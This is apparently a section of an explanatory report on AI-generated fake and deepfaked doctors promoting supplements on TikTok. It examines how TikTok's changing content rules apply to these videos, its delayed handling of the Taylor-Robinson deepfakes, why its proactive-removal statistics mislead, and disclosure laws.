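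Baydili and colleagues treat exposure, belief, behavior and clinical harm as separate outcomes. They found far more studies of how AI produces health content and how accurate it is than studies that directly measured clinical harm. They report a lack of direct evidence that incorrect AI advice has led to delayed treatment, misused medicines, hospital stays or deaths, but caution that such research may exist outside the studies they reviewed.

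The lack of recorded injuries is only weak evidence that the videos are harmless. Science Feedback found a deepfake in which Weening says that turmeric lowers blood sugar. Some studies suggest that a compound in turmeric could help, but it can't replace diabetes medication. If a viewer stopped taking their tablets and ended up in the hospital, the staff would record uncontrolled diabetes and would learn about the video only if someone asked.

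## TikTok's rules and how it applied them

TikTok changed its Community Guidelines, the rules for what people may post, twice while journalists were reporting on fake doctors. A version from May 2024 was in force when Javon Ford exposed Violet. TikTok replaced that version on September 13, 2025, and replaced its successor on September 24, 2026, according to the notice reproduced in Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

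TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a separate company, has run the American app since January 22, 2026. In April it was still using the September 2025 rules. It attached them to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, and said they had not changed since its previous filing.

### What the rules cover

Under the 2025 rules, creators must label "AI-generated or significantly edited content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people". They can use TikTok's own label or add a clear caption, sticker or watermark. If they don't, TikTok may remove the video, restrict it or add the label itself, depending on how much harm the video could do. A generic synthetic voice needs no label, so some of the videos that Hallam flagged for their narration may have complied with the rules.

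TikTok bans AI content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", even if it is labeled. Its examples include a fake report made to look like it came from a real news source, and a public figure who seems to endorse a product they have never discussed. People who aren't public figures get broader protection, because TikTok bans any AI content that uses their likeness without consent.

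The older wording was more useful against invented doctors. TikTok (2024) banned AI content that showed "fake authoritative sources or crisis events", even with a label. An invented gynecologist with 13 years of experience fits that phrase fairly well, although TikTok's only example of authoritative sources was reports from research institutions. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* describes the 2025 rewording as a move to broader coverage, which is true of the summary, but the detailed examples no longer mention fake authorities in general, only fake news sources. The phrase "authoritative sources" now appears in the misinformation rules, which address selective citation of real sources.

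TikTok introduces its examples of matters of public importance with "such as", so it could still include medical advice, but it would have to argue that medical advice qualifies. The 2026 version doesn't make that easier, because the clause that ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* quotes from it has almost the same wording as the 2025 summary.

TikTok bans pretending "to be a fake person or organization" in order to mislead people, which describes an invented doctor almost exactly. It has a separate rule against impersonation, which it defines as "pretending to be someone else" without stating in the display name that the account is a fan or parody account. That rule does not apply to an invented doctor because she does not copy a real person. TikTok can ban an account for breaking either rule.

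Both bans are in a section about deceptive accounts, which leaves a gap. Someone who runs an account in the name of a made-up doctor is plainly posing as a fake person, but the owner of poormaninla, the account in the Humann lawsuit, could say that the doctor in the white coat was only a character in an ad.

TikTok removes false health claims that could cause significant harm, such as serious injury or death. These include promoting "unproven treatments that may be fatal" and discouraging professional care for a life-threatening condition. If the likely harm is only moderate, as with a false cure for the common cold, TikTok leaves the video up but keeps it out of the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos. People can still find it by searching or by opening the account that posted it.

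Anyone who promotes a product in exchange for money, goods or another incentive, such as an affiliate commission, must also turn on TikTok's disclosure setting for commercial content. TikTok keeps undisclosed promotions out of the For You feed and can ban accounts that repeatedly fail to disclose. Paid endorsements must follow TikTok's separate advertising policies as well.

TikTok has stricter rules for products marketed for weight loss. It classes them as "regulated substances", along with medicines, and forbids marketing them with exaggerated claims. It also bans the sale of regulated goods, with limited exceptions. ConductAtlas reports that since September 2026, only verified business accounts and verified TikTok Shop sellers can qualify for those exceptions. Beetroot powder and liver capsules count as regulated substances only if someone sells them for weight loss.

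### Three test cases

TikTok's September 2025 rules prohibit sellers from using a deepfake of a real doctor to sell pills, even with an AI label. Such a video uses a private figure's likeness without consent or, if the doctor is famous enough to be a public figure, fakes an endorsement. Karan Rajan, who has millions of followers, may be a public figure. Moderators don't need to know whether the pills work to apply either rule.

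An unlabeled AI video of an invented doctor selling pills also breaks the rules, but the consequences are less certain. TikTok could add the missing label, or keep the video out of the For You feed if the seller has also hidden a commission. The ban on fake people offers the best grounds for removal, because the avatar's medical career seems to serve only to mislead buyers. But a moderator would first have to establish that the doctor doesn't exist. If the doctor promises dramatic weight loss from the pills, the moderator can remove the video for that claim, whether or not the doctor exists.

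The hardest case for TikTok's rules is an invented doctor who carries an AI label, sells nothing and gives weak advice, such as eating a pineapple and cucumber salad to clear out the gut. The creator has met the labeling rule and has no commission to disclose. The salad is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the claim isn't about treating an illness, so the advice probably falls below the threshold for moderate harm.

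Some weak claims come closer to warranting removal. IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article about the Hallam study, mentions accounts that recommend Coca-Cola mixed with onion for pain. This treatment is false, but pain usually isn't life-threatening, so TikTok's example of the common cold suggests it should leave the video up but keep it out of the For You feed. The article also mentions AI doctors who say that deodorant causes cancer. Cancer is life-threatening, but a viewer who stops using deodorant isn't forgoing treatment. If the doctor told viewers to replace their diabetes medication with a herb, TikTok would have good reason to remove the video.

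The remaining rule is the ban on fake people, and it is debatable whether a label is enough to prevent deception. A viewer who knows that the face is artificial may still assume that a real doctor wrote the script. In the Changsha survey, people gave AI-generated doctors high credibility scores even though they knew the doctors were artificial. Under the 2024 wording, TikTok could have removed the video as a fake authoritative source without deciding whether the label was enough, but under the newer rules the video would probably stay up.

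### The Taylor-Robinson videos

Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes a case that should have been easy for TikTok to resolve. David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, does not use TikTok. On August 11, 2025, a colleague emailed him to ask, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?"

An account called better_healthy_life had altered footage of him speaking at a public health conference about health inequality between the north and south of England. The altered version showed him describing "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom in which a woman sticks one leg out of bed at night because she is too hot. It then showed him recommending a probiotic from Wellness Nest and mentioning a link in his profile. Other videos on the account used footage of his appearance before a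 parliamentary committee that May. A friend told him that his own wife had almost believed the video until their daughter said it was obviously fake.

The university reported the videos to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later, TikTok said the videos did break its guidelines and that it would restrict their visibility and stop recommending them, but it did not take them down.

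The Health Foundation, a British charity that also funds Full Fact's work on health, contacted the fact-checkers on his behalf. Full Fact emailed TikTok on September 24, just over six weeks after the colleague's message, and TikTok then banned the account permanently. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views and 459 comments. The account also had eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, who had never seen them.

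TikTok blamed a moderating error for the delay. It said it had eventually removed the posts for breaking its rules on impersonation and misinformation.

Unclear rules don't easily explain the error. TikTok's 2024 rules, which still applied in August, prohibited AI content that used a private adult's likeness without permission or showed a public figure making a false endorsement. The rules that replaced them on September 13 prohibited the same things.

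The moderators may have judged the health claim and overlooked the copied face, even though the professor had told them he never said any of it. Hot flushes are not life-threatening, so a moderator who saw only dubious advice about menopause would have restricted the video, as TikTok did after the family's report. TikTok has not confirmed this explanation. The same video can stay up as mild misinformation or come down as impersonation, depending on whether the moderator realizes that the professor is real and never said those things.

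### Removals and the 99.3% figure

TikTok has repeatedly removed fake doctors after journalists or fact-checkers asked about them. The accounts Media Matters reported in March 2025 were gone within a week. Later that year, Full Fact asked about fake videos of four American academics, including the Stanford urologist Michael Eisenberg, and TikTok removed those too. In July 2026 it removed the videos the Guardian had sent it, according to IT之家.

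In February 2026, after Science Feedback shared the 18 accounts it had found, TikTok replied that it had removed those that violated its rule against impersonation. Science Feedback doesn't say how many that was. The accounts had names like health.tips.88 rather than the names of the doctors they copied, so TikTok evidently applies the rule to people who appear in an account's videos as well as to the account's name. It is less clear what happened to accounts with doctors who may have been invented, such as wellness6868, which showed an unidentified man in surgical scrubs claiming that raw cacao and beetroot can unclog arteries. TikTok also objected to Science Feedback's headline, and Science Feedback changed "on TikTok" to "on social media", adding that it had investigated the phenomenon on TikTok.

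These episodes show that TikTok had missed videos it was willing to remove once someone pointed them out. They can't show what share of fake-doctor videos TikTok misses, because journalists never see the ones it removes before anyone watches them.

In its reply to Science Feedback, TikTok said that of all the violating content it removed in the third quarter of 2025, it took down 99.3% before anyone reported it. For harmful misinformation, the share was more than 98%. Both figures cover only content that TikTok removed, so they don't measure how much violating content it missed.

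Suppose people post 1,000 fake-doctor videos that break the rules. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| What TikTok does | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Never removed | Proactive removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds few and ignores most reports | 99 | 1 | 900 | 99% |
| Finds most | 891 | 9 | 100 | 99% |
| Finds few but acts on many reports | 99 | 101 | 800 | 49.5% |

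The 99% rate is the share of removed videos that TikTok took down before anyone reported them. Videos that TikTok misses don't count, so the rate is the same whether it misses 900 or 100. If TikTok starts acting on reports, the rate can fall by half, even though fewer fake doctors remain on the app. TikTok told the University of Liverpool that it had found no violations, so those videos were not counted either.

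TikTok's other figures also cover only the content it removed. TikTok (2025) said that automation accounted for over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its guidelines, and that it took down 99% of that content before anybody reported it. In its California filing, TikTok added that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views. The systems therefore seem to act quickly when they recognize a violation. To show how often they miss one, TikTok would have to check a random sample of the videos still on the app and publish the result.

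The filing also suggests why fake doctors get through. Software checks the images, audio and text of each video before it is published. It automatically removes a video only when it rates a violation as very likely, mostly in clear-cut cases such as nudity, and sends other suspicious videos to human moderators. Fake doctors are probably harder to detect because an AI-generated person in a white coat talking about turmeric looks much like a real one.

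TikTok's systems may send videos with many views back to moderators for another review. This makes the most popular videos on healthvibes888 harder to excuse, because moderators either did not review them again or did and left them up.

### AI labels and disclosure laws

TikTok has labeled more than three billion videos as AI-generated, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*). The total covers every kind of AI video, and we can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many went unlabeled.

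Some creators label their AI-generated videos themselves. TikTok labels others using invisible watermarks and Content Credentials, a record of how a file was made that some AI tools attach to it. Content Credentials work only if the tool attaches them and they are still there when the video reaches TikTok. A seller who wants viewers to believe a fake doctor is real has no reason to add a label, so these deceptive videos are probably the least likely to have one.

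The accounts that Science Feedback found generally carried no AI labels. When Science Feedback ran some of their videos through Hive, a commercial detection tool, it generally rated the speech as very likely AI-generated. So software could flag at least some of the videos TikTok had left unlabeled. But Science Feedback was checking videos it already suspected. TikTok would have to run such a tool on all its uploads, and even a low error rate would wrongly label many videos of real people as AI-generated.

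In July 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* that TikTok would test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine. This could work better against fake doctors than judging each video separately, because an account that posts the same script with five different faces is suspicious even if each video seems harmless. On October 1, 黃 still described the test as weeks away. TikTok was also testing a setting that lets users choose how much AI content they see, though it can filter out only what TikTok recognizes as AI. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that TikTok announced more transparency tools in November.

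Some laws require disclosure, but they also cover invented doctors less clearly than copied ones. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons", objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. That plainly covers a copy of Taylor-Robinson but may not cover Violet's gynecologist. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI systems from implying that a licensed human professional is giving the advice. The ban applies whether or not the professional exists, but it seems to be aimed at chatbots, and a seller who posts a finished video might argue that it doesn't apply.
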